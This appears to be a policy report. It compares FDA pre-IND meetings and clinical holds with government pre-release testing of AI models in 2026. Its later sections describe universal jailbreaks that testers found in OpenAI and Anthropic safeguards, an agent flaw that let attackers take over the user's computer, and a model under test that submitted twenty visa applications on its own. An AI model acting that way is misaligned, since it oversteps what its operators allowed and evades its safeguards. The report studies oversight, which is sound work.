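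Investigators often change their plans. In the French study, they submitted at least one amendment to 43 percent of the protocols after the committee had approved them, most commonly to change the number of participants, the eligibility criteria or the timetable. A comparison of the protocols that American sponsors first filed with the trials they eventually ran would therefore include many differences that had nothing to do with the FDA.

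We can allow for this by multiplying the estimate of negotiated changes by *a*, the share that are substantial and would not have happened otherwise. Nobody has measured *a* either, but if *r* is 0.75 and *a* is one-third, the estimate falls from 26.7 percent to 8.9 percent, the same as the hold rate. If *a* is one-tenth, it falls to 2.7 percent, and holds account for most of the FDA's influence during the thirty-day review.

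Holds should not all be given full weight either, because some concern problems that the sponsor would soon have found itself, and some end within days. In 1999, CBER's computer system had a separate code for letters telling a sponsor that the FDA had put its IND on hold and had already lifted the hold because the sponsor had fixed the problem before the letter went out. These cases count as holds, although they may have affected the trial less than a negotiated change that halved the dose.

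On average, though, a hold probably matters more than a negotiated change. Of the 125 INDs that CDER put on hold in fiscal 2013, a large minority had not become active a year later. Some of those trials may never have taken place, while a sponsor that negotiates a change usually gets to run at least part of the trial it wanted. So even if the FDA negotiated three changes for every hold, it would not necessarily have three times as much influence through negotiation as through holds.

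### Influence that leaves no file

Even a complete set of IND files would not show everything that sponsors do because of the FDA. The following effects are plausible, but hardly anyone outside the companies involved can observe them:

- **Trials redesigned before filing.** If a company lowers its dose because it expects reviewers to object, the IND contains only the lower dose.
- **Trials that sponsors never submit.** A company learns at a pre-IND meeting that it needs a $5 million animal study, and drops the drug. There are minutes of the meeting but no IND, so the case would not appear in any statistic based on INDs. Park and colleagues, for example, left pre-submission files out of their analysis to avoid counting the same product twice.
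- **Trials that move abroad.** A company that expects a long argument about its toxicology data runs its first trial in Australia instead. It may come back to the FDA two years later with human data that make the argument unnecessary.
- **Research that nobody proposes.** Investors know roughly what evidence the FDA will demand for a new type of gene therapy, and they fund a different company.
- **Requests that doctors never make.** A doctor needs the drug company's agreement before applying for expanded access, and Gottlieb called companies' willingness or ability to provide the drug the most common obstacle. One of their concerns was how the FDA would treat reports of side effects in these patients, who are often sicker than those in trials. If a company refuses for that reason, the FDA has affected the patient's treatment without ever receiving a request.

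These effects are hard to attribute as well as hard to see. A company that drops a drug after a pre-IND meeting may have been running out of money, and one that runs its trial in Australia may have chosen it because trials there are cheaper. Some of the influence is harmful, as when a sponsor abandons a safe and useful drug because it overestimated what the FDA would require. Reviewers never hear about that trial, so they can't correct the sponsor's guess the way they can correct a mistaken request of their own when a sponsor disputes it.

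## What does early contact with the FDA achieve, and what does it cost?

Sponsors and FDA reviewers both value early contact, and drugs whose sponsors had a pre-IND meeting have reached approval years sooner than others. But we can't tell from that comparison whether the meetings saved the time, and the main independent assessment of communication between sponsors and the FDA did not measure clinical holds or trial safety. The drawbacks are easier to identify, though few of them have been measured well either.

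### Three years faster?

In early 2013, Anne Pariser, then an FDA official responsible for rare diseases, described a comparison of new drugs the agency approved from 2010 through 2012. On average, clinical development took over three years less when the sponsor had held a pre-IND meeting. For orphan drugs, which treat rare diseases, it took six years less, about half as long. Pariser did not say how many drugs were in each group or mention any adjustment for differences between the groups.

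She acknowledged that many factors affect the speed of development, but thought the findings underscored the value of early communication. In a newsletter a year later, the NIH Intramural Research Program cited the same comparison and told researchers that meeting early with the FDA might significantly shorten development.

Preventing holds can't explain a gap of three years. About 9 percent of initial INDs went on hold in fiscal 2013. Even if every hold lasted a full year and a meeting always prevented it, meetings would save only about one month on average. The rest of the gap would have to come from better planning of later trials, or from differences between the drugs unrelated to the meeting.

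One such difference is the age of the programs. A drug approved in 2012 after six years of development started in 2006, while one that took twelve years started in 2000. If pre-IND meetings became more common in between, the faster programs would have had more of them simply because they were newer. Pariser did not report how common meetings were in earlier years, but it seems likely that they were rarer. Suppose that 100 drugs won approval in 2012, half of each kind, and that meetings had no effect on speed:

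| | Started in 2000, took 12 years | Started in 2006, took 6 years | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had a meeting | 5 drugs | 30 drugs | 6.9 years |
| Had no meeting | 45 drugs | 20 drugs | 10.2 years |

In this invented example, the drugs with a meeting look 3.3 years faster, although no meeting saved anyone a day.

Sponsors also choose whether to ask for a meeting. A company organized enough to prepare a good briefing package probably runs its trials well too. CDER's manual suggests a meeting when a sponsor has already done much of a drug's early development abroad, so some of these drugs may have needed less work in the United States whatever the reviewers advised. The bias could be in the opposite direction if companies with the hardest scientific problems are the most eager for advice.

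The comparison also leaves out every drug that failed. Suppose reviewers tell ten sponsors that they need a long animal study, and the five with the slowest programs give up. The average development time for approved drugs with a meeting falls, even though the advice did not speed up any of them. Pariser also compared only clinical development times, so if a sponsor spends an extra year on animal studies before the first trial because of the meeting, the comparison doesn't count that year.

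### A lottery for second meetings

The FDA could find out more by offering a second pre-IND meeting to half of the sponsors that want one, chosen by lottery. No sponsor would lose anything it gets now. The FDA would follow both groups from the day of the lottery, including sponsors that drop their drug, go abroad or never use the second meeting. Because chance would decide who got the offer, well-organized companies and difficult drugs should be about equally common in both groups.

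This would test the value of additional contact. To test the first meeting the same way, the FDA would have to turn away sponsors whose requests it has said it will honor. But it could randomize whether sponsors get a conversation or a written response, because its guidance already lets it choose the format.

Holds would be a poor main outcome because they are uncommon. The FDA would need about 2,400 new INDs, far more than CDER received in fiscal 2013, to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a fall in the hold rate from 9 to 6 percent at the usual threshold for statistical significance. Counting potential hold issues would be more practical. If reviewers find such issues in 18 percent of INDs, about 1,100 INDs would be enough to detect a fall to 12 percent.

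### Does a meeting prevent holds or make trials safer?

According to the NIH newsletter, a pre-IND meeting could also spare researchers a hold over missing information. This is plausible, but the newsletter included no figures, and we can't estimate the effect from CBER's falling hold rate because the center changed several things at once.

A simple comparison of hold rates could make helpful meetings look harmful. Suppose a meeting lowers the risk of a hold from 20 to 15 percent for novel drugs and from 5 to 4 percent for familiar ones. If 80 of 100 novel drugs get a meeting but only 20 of 100 familiar ones do, the hold rate is about 13 percent with a meeting and 8 percent without. The rate is higher with a meeting, even though meetings helped both kinds of drug, because sponsors of the riskier drugs asked for them more often.

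The FDA promised in its user-fee agreement to have an outside contractor assess how it communicates with sponsors. The contractor, Eastern Research Group, followed 147 active commercial INDs for a year, sat in on meetings, and interviewed 98 people from sponsors and 132 FDA reviewers for its *PDUFA VI IND Communications Assessment* (2020). Most interviewees described communication between sponsors and the FDA as clear, effective and timely. Most sponsors also considered it very important for improving their programs or making decisions about them.

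The contractor mainly measured how well both sides followed the process, such as whether requests were complete and replies arrived on time. It did not measure holds or injuries to trial participants. Its sample was also badly suited to judging pre-IND meetings. A company that dropped its drug after a discouraging meeting had no active IND, so it could not be included. Only 16 of the 147 INDs were in phase 1 alone, and the contractor replaced INDs that seemed unlikely to have any communication during the year.

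Eastern Research Group's *Product Quality Information Request Communications Assessment* (2025) covers manufacturing questions raised during the review of marketing applications, so it does not fill the gap.

The data on communication at the end of development are firmer. In October 2012, the FDA began a program of closer communication with companies while it reviewed their applications to market novel drugs. According to the FDA's *PDUFA V Program Assessment, Final Report* (2017), the agency approved 120 of 219 applications (55 percent) in the first round of review before the program, and 136 of 171 (80 percent) under it.

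That is a large increase, but better applications or more lenient reviewers could also have produced it. First-round approvals have since fallen from highs of 67 percent of standard applications and 92 percent of priority ones to 56 and 77 percent in fiscal 2024, according to the trade group BIO (2025). A higher approval rate also doesn't show that the drugs or the trials were safer.

Safety would be hard to measure directly because serious injuries are rare in small first trials. The FDA could instead ask independent toxicologists and physicians to rate the safety of two versions of each protocol, one written before FDA reviewers gave advice and one written after, without telling the raters which came first.

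### Waiting and reviewers' time

*Operation TrialBlazer* (2026), a roadmap from the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), puts the average time from the meeting request to the IND at 380 days, with a range of almost 700 days. The wait for the meeting is up to 60 days, about a sixth of that average. Much of the rest is work the sponsor would have to do anyway, such as finishing animal studies.

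The wait can be longer if the FDA misses its deadlines. BIO notes that in fiscal 2024 the agency met only 23 of its 32 procedural goals, which include its deadlines for meetings. BIO's members want faster service, but the count comes from the FDA's own performance report.

How much the wait hurts a sponsor depends on what it can do in the meantime. Pariser advised researchers to schedule the meeting before their animal toxicity studies, so that they don't pay for the wrong ones. A company that does this may have to leave a laboratory booking open for two months. If it starts the studies before the meeting, it may learn on day 60 that it chose the wrong species.

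Sponsors who ask early also have less data to show. Eastern Research Group found that sponsors hoping for specific advice were sometimes frustrated when reviewers had too little data to give it and referred them to published guidance instead, and it saw no easy solution.

Early contact also takes up reviewers' time. The reviewers Eastern Research Group interviewed complained of heavy workloads and staff shortages, which sometimes led to burnout. A standard meeting lasts an hour, but preparing for it and writing it up take much longer. To use invented numbers, if eight reviewers each spent two days on a meeting, giving 500 sponsors a second meeting would take 8,000 working days, or about 35 people working for a year. Unless the FDA hired more staff, much of that time would come out of other reviews, including the thirty-day reviews of other sponsors' trials.

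### Advice that changes

Sponsors also risk acting on advice that the FDA later withdraws. In Eastern Research Group's interviews, 82 percent of respondents reported no change in the agency's advice over the life of their IND, which averaged six years. When advice did change, it changed mostly because of new data, and sponsors reported no major harm to their programs.

The assessment's text reports that sponsors noticed more changes, but its table reports that FDA reviewers did. The overall figure of 82 percent fits only if the table swaps the two groups, so sponsors probably saw more changes than reviewers thought they had made.

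More importantly, the contractor tracked advice only from the start of the IND. It would have missed any case in which reviewers accepted a sponsor's animal studies at the pre-IND meeting and rejected them a year later, which is the change a sponsor has most reason to fear after that meeting. Sponsors therefore can't use the 82 percent figure to judge how far to rely on pre-IND advice.

There is even less evidence on whether different review divisions give different advice. Eastern Research Group found that communication practices were generally consistent across divisions. Reviewers in the office for antimicrobial drugs sent about nine information requests per IND during the year, while several other offices sent fewer than three. However, the sample was too small to rule out chance, and the number of requests doesn't show whether two divisions would answer the same question the same way.

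### An advantage for experienced companies

Companies that have dealt with the FDA before know how to ask a good question and how much data to send. They may also know whom to call. Eastern Research Group found rare cases in which sponsors with a long history at the agency contacted reviewers directly, although they were supposed to go through the project manager.

Newcomers can struggle with the basic requirements. Only about half of all meeting requests in the assessment contained every required item. Small sponsors averaged 6.3 information requests per IND, compared with 4.0 for large companies. This could mean small sponsors' applications had more gaps, but the difference was not statistically significant.

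Early contact could narrow this gap as well as widen it. A two-person start-up gains more from being able to ask the FDA what it wants, because it can't hire former FDA reviewers to guess, as a large company can. Some interviewees said that smaller or less experienced sponsors communicated with the FDA more often.

### Data the FDA does not need

In August 2026, Mikhail, then CBER's acting director, wrote that sponsors "routinely over-submit data" because they fear clinical holds and because the FDA's guidance was not written specifically for phase 1. He gave no figures and was arguing for the agency's Expedited IND Pilot, but his claim is more credible because he was admitting that his own agency had been unclear.

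HHS says, for example, that some companies submit more than six months of data on a drug's stability, although the FDA recommends only enough to cover the planned trial. Others describe the commercial manufacturing process or catalog every impurity before anyone knows whether the drug works. Unnecessary toxicology studies also use animals, and developing a single antibody can take hundreds of animals.

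This can be a bad choice even for a cautious company. Suppose a company fears a three-month hold, so it delays its IND by three months to collect stability data that reviewers don't need. It has accepted a certain delay to avoid a possible one of the same length. That makes sense only if a hold would hurt the company in other ways, such as by frightening investors, or if the company wrongly believes that a hold is almost inevitable without the data.

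A pre-IND meeting should help, because the company can ask whether it needs the data. But meetings also give reviewers a chance to ask for more. In its summary of a policy meeting, the Duke Clinical Research Institute argues that early FDA feedback that goes beyond whether a trial is safe to proceed, together with heavy manufacturing requirements, can delay American trials by years compared with those in other countries (DCRI, 2026).

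Clearer wording may not be enough to fix this. Eastern Research Group found that nearly all meeting minutes properly distinguished requirements from advice, and nearly all sponsors said the distinction was clear. Yet participants at the Reagan-Udall Foundation's roundtable in March 2026 complained that optional items had become requirements in practice. Communication may have worsened in between, or the problem may come from the emails sent during the thirty-day review, which are less formal than minutes. Sponsors may also know that something is optional and do it anyway to stay on good terms with the reviewers.

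### The Reagan-Udall recommendations

The foundation published the roundtable's recommendations in June. They include better practices for pre-IND meetings and IND reviews, clearer data requirements, and better clinical hold and "safe to proceed" letters.

In August, the Reagan-Udall Foundation's *Detailed Crosswalk* matched these recommendations to plans that the FDA and HHS had already announced. It linked the recommendation on pre-IND meetings to the government's plan for repeated contact before filing. A match means that the recommendation and the plan address the same subject, but the FDA may not have adopted the recommendation.

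The recommendations also rest on opinion. Winckler (2026), testifying for the foundation before a House subcommittee in July, called her testimony "a faithful report of what stakeholders have told us" and did not advocate any specific legislation. Still, better letters would be an easy first step. Clearly listing the optional comments in a "safe to proceed" message takes a reviewer a few extra minutes, while a second meeting takes a whole team days.

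### Delays at trial sites

Some former FDA officials think the attention to the agency is misplaced. Harpreet Singh, who directed an oncology division there, told BioSpace that the FDA "is not the primary source of most delays in early phase clinical trials". She blamed the time and money it takes to get hospitals ready, along with review by their ethics committees. Hilary Marston, a former chief medical officer of the FDA, agreed, saying there would be no progress "until we take care of the site issues".

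Singh now works for a company that runs trials for drug makers and often places them in Australia or Europe, so she knows these delays well, but her clients' complaints may be mostly about the stage her company handles. Dave Penake, chief executive of the drug company Saol Therapeutics, blamed both stages. He estimated that using one central ethics committee per trial could save six to twelve months, but he also complained that before the first human dose, the United States requires animal and laboratory data that some countries don't require until phase 2.

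HHS's figures are inconclusive. The department says that much of the delay comes before the IND, but also that ethics review and contract negotiations can add as much as 13 months before the first patient enrolls. That is about as long as the average of 380 days from meeting request to IND, but the 13 months is a maximum, not an average, and the 380 days include useful work. In Australia, a trial can begin less than 70 days after the sponsor submits its final protocol.

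The time early contact could save also depends on whether FDA review and trial setup overlap. Some ethics committees wait for the FDA's decision before they review a protocol, so a trial that clears the FDA a month earlier can start a month earlier. But if a hospital needs eight months to negotiate its contract and began only recently, the company will still have to wait for the contract, even with a faster IND.

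## What do AI testing institutes and developers settle before a model is released?

Before a release, AI developers and government testing institutes mostly work on a model's safeguards, the training and filters meant to stop it from helping with things like cyberattacks or biological weapons. OpenAI and Anthropic have described fixing weaknesses that British and American government testers found. But neither country's institute can order a developer to fix anything or postpone a release. In June 2026, the US government used export controls to force a leading model offline three days after its launch.

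### The British and American institutes

Britain set up what is now the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) in 2023. UK AISI says it works with developers to help governments understand the risks of AI and to help the companies make their systems more secure.

Its American counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) in the Department of Commerce. It began under President Biden as the U.S. AI Safety Institute. By mid-October 2026 it had been renamed again, to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), but its main agreements with developers predate that change.

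CAISI gets $10 million a year, about one-eighth of UK AISI's budget, according to La Nación's *Staff at the US center for AI safety*, an Associated Press story from November 2026. The government hired a director for CAISI in April and fired him within days. His replacement resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST has been acting director since.

### What the testers get

Both institutes do pre-deployment testing, meaning they evaluate a model before its developer releases it. They can do this only if the developer gives them access.

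The first American agreements, with OpenAI and Anthropic, date from 2024. NIST announced then that the institute planned to work with its British counterpart to give both companies feedback on possible safety improvements. In May 2026, CAISI signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, having renegotiated the earlier ones to fit the Trump administration's AI policy. By then it had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*.

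Under these agreements, developers frequently give CAISI versions of a model with reduced safeguards or none. If a model refuses to write code for a cyberattack, testers can't tell whether it is unable to or has only learned to decline. Experts from other agencies can join the evaluations, in classified settings if necessary, and give feedback through a task force called TRAINS. The announcement mentions "voluntary product improvements" as one aim, but it doesn't mention a minimum testing period or a duty to act on the results.

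In September 2025, both companies described the access they had given. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) covers tests of its protections against biological misuse, and Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) covers the filters that block harmful requests to its Claude models. Between them, the testers received:

- **Unprotected models.** Both companies supplied "helpful-only" versions, which lack some or all of the usual restrictions.
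- **Unfinished safeguards.** Testers could attack prototypes before any customer depended on them.
- **Internal documents.** These included the companies' rules on what the models must refuse and, from Anthropic, a list of weaknesses it already knew about.
- **Live data from the safeguards.** Anthropic let testers see the scores its filters gave each request. OpenAI let UK AISI read the reasoning of the AI systems that monitor its models.
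- **Room to keep trying.** OpenAI switched off the system that would normally ban an account for this kind of activity.

A real attacker would have none of this, so the testers probably found some weaknesses that few outsiders could have. The testers could also find weaknesses sooner, which matters when the launch is weeks away.

Testing did not follow a fixed schedule. UK AISI began testing OpenAI's safeguards in May 2025 and was still testing them when the company released ChatGPT Agent in July and GPT-5 in August. UK AISI and OpenAI met about once a week. Anthropic gave the institutes access at various stages of development and talked to them daily during critical phases.

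### Up to thirty days

In June 2026, President Trump ordered several departments to design a voluntary framework for testing "covered frontier models" (Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, Federal Register, 2026). The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models are covered, based on a classified assessment of their cyber capabilities. A developer can ask whether its model is covered and then give the government access for up to 30 days before sharing the model with other trusted partners, chosen jointly with the government.

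The length of this period was also negotiated. A draft from May allowed up to 90 days, and some in the industry wanted 14 days, according to the lobbying firm BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026).

Under the order, the government gets access to a model at most thirty days before the trusted partners do, and the partners may get it well before the public. A company that plans to give a model to its partners on October 1 could give the government access on September 1, but the order's wording would also allow it to wait until September 28. In either case, the company could go ahead on October 1 whatever the testers had found.

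*US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the White House finalized its framework for testing AI models at the beginning of August, weeks after rogue AI agents had broken into companies' systems. The White House had still not published the text on September 10, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, so outsiders could not check what developers had been invited to agree to.

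CAISI has stopped publishing its reports on the safety of AI systems, and in August members of Congress began asking why. Two former officials told the Associated Press that its staff now report informally to an office of the White House. Some critics fear the administration could alter or mute findings that the industry dislikes. Others think being closer to the president could bring CAISI more attention and money.

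### How Britain lost access for a while

A voluntary agreement between an institute and a developer doesn't guarantee access, even if both sides want to honor it. In September 2026, the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from British testers while it made sure US systems were secure, according to a report that Reuters relayed (*White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers*, Deccan Chronicle, 2026).

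Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, counted this as the second time in a month that Anthropic had not submitted a model to UK AISI. The institute had already published a letter about Mythos 5.1, an Anthropic model with especially strong hacking abilities. Anthropic had told the institute that no organization outside the United States had access to the model.

The British government lobbied for a change, and in October its AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, announced that UK AISI was again testing the latest models. He named only one, Google's Gemini 4 Argon, according to The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*. NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy* says this reversed a US policy that had required White House approval first. When a reporter asked how long the arrangement would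 last, Narayan answered that a country relying on someone else's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

### Weaknesses that developers fixed

The best-documented case of a change before release is UK AISI's work on OpenAI's biological safeguards in 2025. The institute's testers looked for universal jailbreaks, which are techniques that bypass a model's safeguards for a whole class of harmful requests. They attacked a prototype, OpenAI strengthened it, and they attacked it again.

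UK AISI submitted more than a dozen detailed reports of weaknesses. In response, OpenAI changed parts of the product, corrected errors in how it enforced its rules, and trained some of its filters further. It also fixed settings that had let harmful material in or out undetected.

By the end, UK AISI could still get past the safeguards, but this took sophisticated techniques, and its attempts triggered many warnings. An ordinary user who tried the same thing would probably have lost their account before succeeding. OpenAI reports that the institute considered the safeguards substantially stronger than before.

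OpenAI does not date the individual fixes. Since the work began in May and the first of the two products came out in July, some fixes were probably made before either launch. Others may have reached ChatGPT Agent only after its release.

CAISI made its best-known finding about ChatGPT Agent after release. It had used its early access to learn how the system worked, but it found two security flaws in the released version. Under certain conditions, an attacker could have combined them with another technique to take control of the computer the agent was using and impersonate the user on websites where they had logged in. The attack worked about half the time. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day of learning of them. Early access may well have helped CAISI find the flaws, but customers were exposed until the fix.

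Anthropic also reports that both institutes tested several versions of its filters before it released Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, and that they found weaknesses before and after deployment. Anthropic patched some of these individually, but it restructured its safeguards in response to one universal jailbreak, because a patch would have stopped that technique and left similar ones working. The restructuring is probably the largest change that either company attributes to government testers, although Anthropic does not say whether it happened before a launch.

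The companies wrote these accounts, chose which findings to include, and had an interest in looking cooperative. The institutes confirm the accounts only in general terms. NIST credits CAISI's work with concrete security improvements at both companies but, like UK AISI, refers readers to the companies' posts for details. Still, OpenAI and Anthropic would have had little reason to invent weaknesses in their own products, and doing so would have been risky because the testers could contradict them.

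Neither post mentions a launch delayed or canceled because of an institute's findings. The changes were all to safeguards and product security, which a company can often improve in days or weeks. If testers objected to an ability the model acquired in training, the developer might have to retrain the model or withhold it from the public.

### Tests without a clear result

An institute can also test a model without asking the developer to change anything. For instance, UK AISI measures how far models get in simulated attacks on computer networks. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 failed to complete a simulated attack on an industrial control system, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. The government can learn from such a result what the model can do, but the result doesn't identify a fault. The institute also cautions that ordinary users may not have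 access to the same abilities.

UK AISI also tested GPT-5.5's safeguards and found a universal jailbreak that worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had supplied, including in longer tasks where the model acts as an agent. A failure this broad gives a developer a strong reason to fix the safeguards, but only retesting can show whether the fix works.

It is harder to identify an institute's influence on GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI began releasing in September 2026. OpenAI says the model is much harder to jailbreak than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and bases this claim partly on a program of "internal and external jailbreak testing and remediation". OpenAI reports that Astra refused 91.5 percent of requests on its own cyber jailbreak tests, up from 59 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol, but it attributes the improvement to new training techniques.

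Suppose a company fixes twenty weaknesses before a launch. Its own staff found fifteen of them, contractors found three, and UK AISI found two. The company can truthfully report that it fixed twenty weaknesses after internal and external testing, but the institute was responsible for two at most, and perhaps for neither if the staff would have found them a week later. (These numbers are invented.)

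Developers make some of the most consequential decisions themselves. OpenAI tightened the isolation and monitoring of Astra inside the company and required the model to pass an alignment evaluation, a check for unwanted behavior, before staff could use it. Reuters reported in September that OpenAI had shelved the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, after internal safety tests. Because OpenAI based that decision on its own tests, it is not evidence that government testing works, although the company may have considered how the government was likely to react.

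Outside evaluators may soon be involved earlier. In his September essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to embedding third-party evaluators, and OpenAI's Sam Altman promised to do the same. Embedded evaluators could notice a problem months before an institute that gets thirty days with a nearly finished model. However, they would be there at the company's invitation, and neither promise gives them a legal right to stop a release.

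### Why Claude Fable 5 went offline

On June 9, 2026, Anthropic released two versions of the same model. Claude Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was available to everyone, while Mythos 5 had fewer and was available only to selected partners, who used it to defend computer systems. On June 12, the government ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals from both, wherever they were. *Fable's Return and Fallout* reports that the order came from the Department of Commerce. The order took effect immediately, and Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone.

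Neowin reported that the letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. and did not explain the national security concern. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the government issued the directive after it learned of a report by Amazon researchers. The researchers had found a way to get Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities despite its safeguards and, in one case, to write code demonstrating how to exploit one.

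Anthropic thought the problem was minor. In its own tests, several weaker models found the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tried could write the same demonstration. It had also set Fable 5's filters to block many requests that were probably harmless, and it thought Amazon's technique had gotten only requests of this kind past them. But Anthropic wanted its product back on sale, and the government may have seen the risk differently.

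Anthropic changed the safeguards anyway. Working with the government, it trained a new filter that blocks the technique in more than 99 percent of cases. The filter also blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary programming. CAISI tested both the old and new safeguards and, according to Anthropic, agreed that they were extremely strong.

The government approved renewed access to Mythos 5 for some American organizations on June 26 and lifted the controls on June 30. Fable 5 became available again on July 1, nineteen days after it went offline.

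In the same announcement, Anthropic made several commitments to the government. For models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, it will provide expanded early access to the model and its safeguards and assign technical staff to help the evaluators. It will also report significant jailbreaks quickly and set aside computing power for government research. Anthropic presents these commitments partly as a continuation of nearly two years of cooperation. It also has an obvious reason to want the government to see its next model early, because its main product had just been offline for almost three weeks.

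Anthropic complained that governments had no agreed standard for when a jailbreak justifies intervening. It is drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others, which would score a jailbreak on four criteria:

1. **How much it adds** to what an attacker can already do with existing tools.
2. **How many kinds of attack** it works for.
3. **How easily someone can turn it into a real attack.** A technique that works on the first try scores higher than one that takes a skilled person many attempts.
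4. **How easily someone can get hold of it.** A method that is already online scores higher than one that takes specialist knowledge to find.

If Anthropic's account is accurate, the Amazon technique would score low on the first criterion because weaker models could do the same. The proposal is also voluntary, and a government could still act on a jailbreak with a low score.

### Who can legally delay or restrict a model?

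Testing institutes have no legal authority to order a developer to stop a release, but some other parts of government have something close to it.

| | What it can do about a release |
|---|---|
| UK AISI | Test a model if the developer allows it, and report what it finds |
| CAISI | The same |
| US Department of Commerce | Use export controls to cut off foreign nationals |
| European Commission | Require a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model in the European Union |
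| California | Fine a large developer that breaks the state's transparency rules |

Section 3(c) of the June US executive order bars reading the testing framework as authority for mandatory licensing, preclearance or permits. But this covers only that section, and another provision leaves agencies' existing legal powers intact. Ten days after Trump signed the order, the government issued an export-control directive that did much of what a licensing system could have done. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* calls the directive an escalation in the use of export controls. Export controls are an awkward way to regulate safety because they depend on who uses a model, not on how dangerous it is. In principle, a developer that could verify users' nationality could have kept serving Americans the same model with the same weakness.

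The White House accord of September 29, 2026, which Trump and several leading AI companies signed, is voluntary and gives nobody the power to stop a release.

In October, the White House announced that AI companies must disclose and remedy security incidents involving their models. *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026) first reported the announcement, which came after Anthropic told the State Department that a model it was testing had submitted twenty visa applications through a public form. The White House called this a national security obligation, not a voluntary step, but its statement did not specify any penalties or means of enforcement, according to *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure* (Aydogan, 2026). Because the visa incident happened during testing, the reporting duty could alert the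 government to problems before a model is released.

A week later, CAISSI, the NSA and the federal cybersecurity agency CISA published ten voluntary recommendations for companies that train or test AI agents (summarized in The National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*). One is to start or resume a training run, evaluation or deployment only when the company's leadership is satisfied with the risk assessment, which leaves the decision with the developer.

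The European Commission has been able to enforce the EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose models since August 2, 2026. Developers don't need its approval to release a model, but under Article 93 it can require them to reduce a serious risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. It can fine a developer that doesn't comply up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Before making such a demand, the Commission may open a "structured dialogue" with the developer. If the developer offers to fix the problem, the Commission can turn that offer into a published, legally binding commitment and close the matter. Neither UK AISI nor CAISI can make a developer's offer legally binding.

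California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents. The state can seek fines of up to $1 million per violation, but the law doesn't require developers to get permission before releasing a model. New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. OpenAI wants Congress to build on the state laws but have the federal government, through a stronger CAISI, lead the testing of the most advanced systems.

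The American AI Security Act, a bill that Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler introduced in Congress on November 10, 2026, would make testing mandatory. Before first releasing a covered model, or after substantially modifying one, a developer would have to give the NSA access to it and information about its training, safety tests and deployment plans. The NSA would have 30 days to evaluate the model for serious cyber, chemical, biological and radiological risks, and could take another 30.

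Gottheimer's bill would generally require the developer to carry out the NSA's recommendations before deploying the model. But if the government missed its deadline, the developer could deploy it anyway, much as a drug trial can start when the FDA doesn't respond. The House referred the bill to its Energy and Commerce and Intelligence committees, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*. A week after introducing the bill, Gottheimer argued that outside testing organizations can help developers but lack the capacity and security clearances to replace a government review.

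## Would early engagement work for AI as it does for drugs?

Early testing already gets AI developers to fix weaknesses when the fix is easy. It probably won't get them to accept a burdensome change, such as a two-month delay, unless someone has the power to stop the release. AI lacks most of the conditions that lead drug companies to follow FDA advice, although in June 2026 the US government showed how quickly it can improvise one of them.

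### Eight conditions

| Condition | New drugs | AI models in the US and Britain, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Compulsory filing | Yes, an IND before most first trials | No |
| Waiting period | Thirty days | No, only a voluntary period of up to thirty days in the US |
| Hold power | Yes | Not at the testing institutes, though the US has used export controls as a substitute |
| Known standard for refusal | Yes, five published grounds in phase 1 | No |
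| Required data | Animal results, manufacturing details and a protocol | No, testers get what the developer gives them |
| Repeated dealings | Yes | Yes |
| Reviewers who know several companies' products | Yes | Partly |
| Faults fixable within weeks | Often, if the protocol is at fault | Often, if the safeguards are at fault |

The European Union comes closer, because the Commission can restrict or recall a model.

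Of the conditions that make early engagement work, repeated dealings are the one AI meets best. AI companies release new models every two months, according to David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser quoted in IANS's *US rejects 'FDA for AI' at G20* (2026). A developer that ignores the testers on one model may therefore need their cooperation on the next.

Testers can also compare companies, as FDA reviewers do. CAISI, the American institute, has agreements with five developers. Under its new name, CAISSI, it worked with Scale AI to release a test of 600 chemistry questions whose answers could serve good or bad purposes. Scale has run the test on about 30 leading models, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*. Testers can use such results to tell a developer that its model answers dangerous questions more readily than its rivals' models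 do. But much of this knowledge is in the heads of the staff, who may also leave an institute that keeps losing its directors.

Developers can fix some faults in weeks, but not others. Anthropic, for example, trained a new filter for Claude Fable 5 in less than three weeks. A dangerous ability that a model picked up in training is more like a missing three-month animal study, which no quick amendment can fix.

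The missing conditions make one another worse. A developer that doesn't have to file can skip the tests or hand over the model two days before the launch. And because no law specifies what data a developer must provide, testers lack one of the FDA's most useful powers, the ability to stop a developer from going ahead when evidence is missing.

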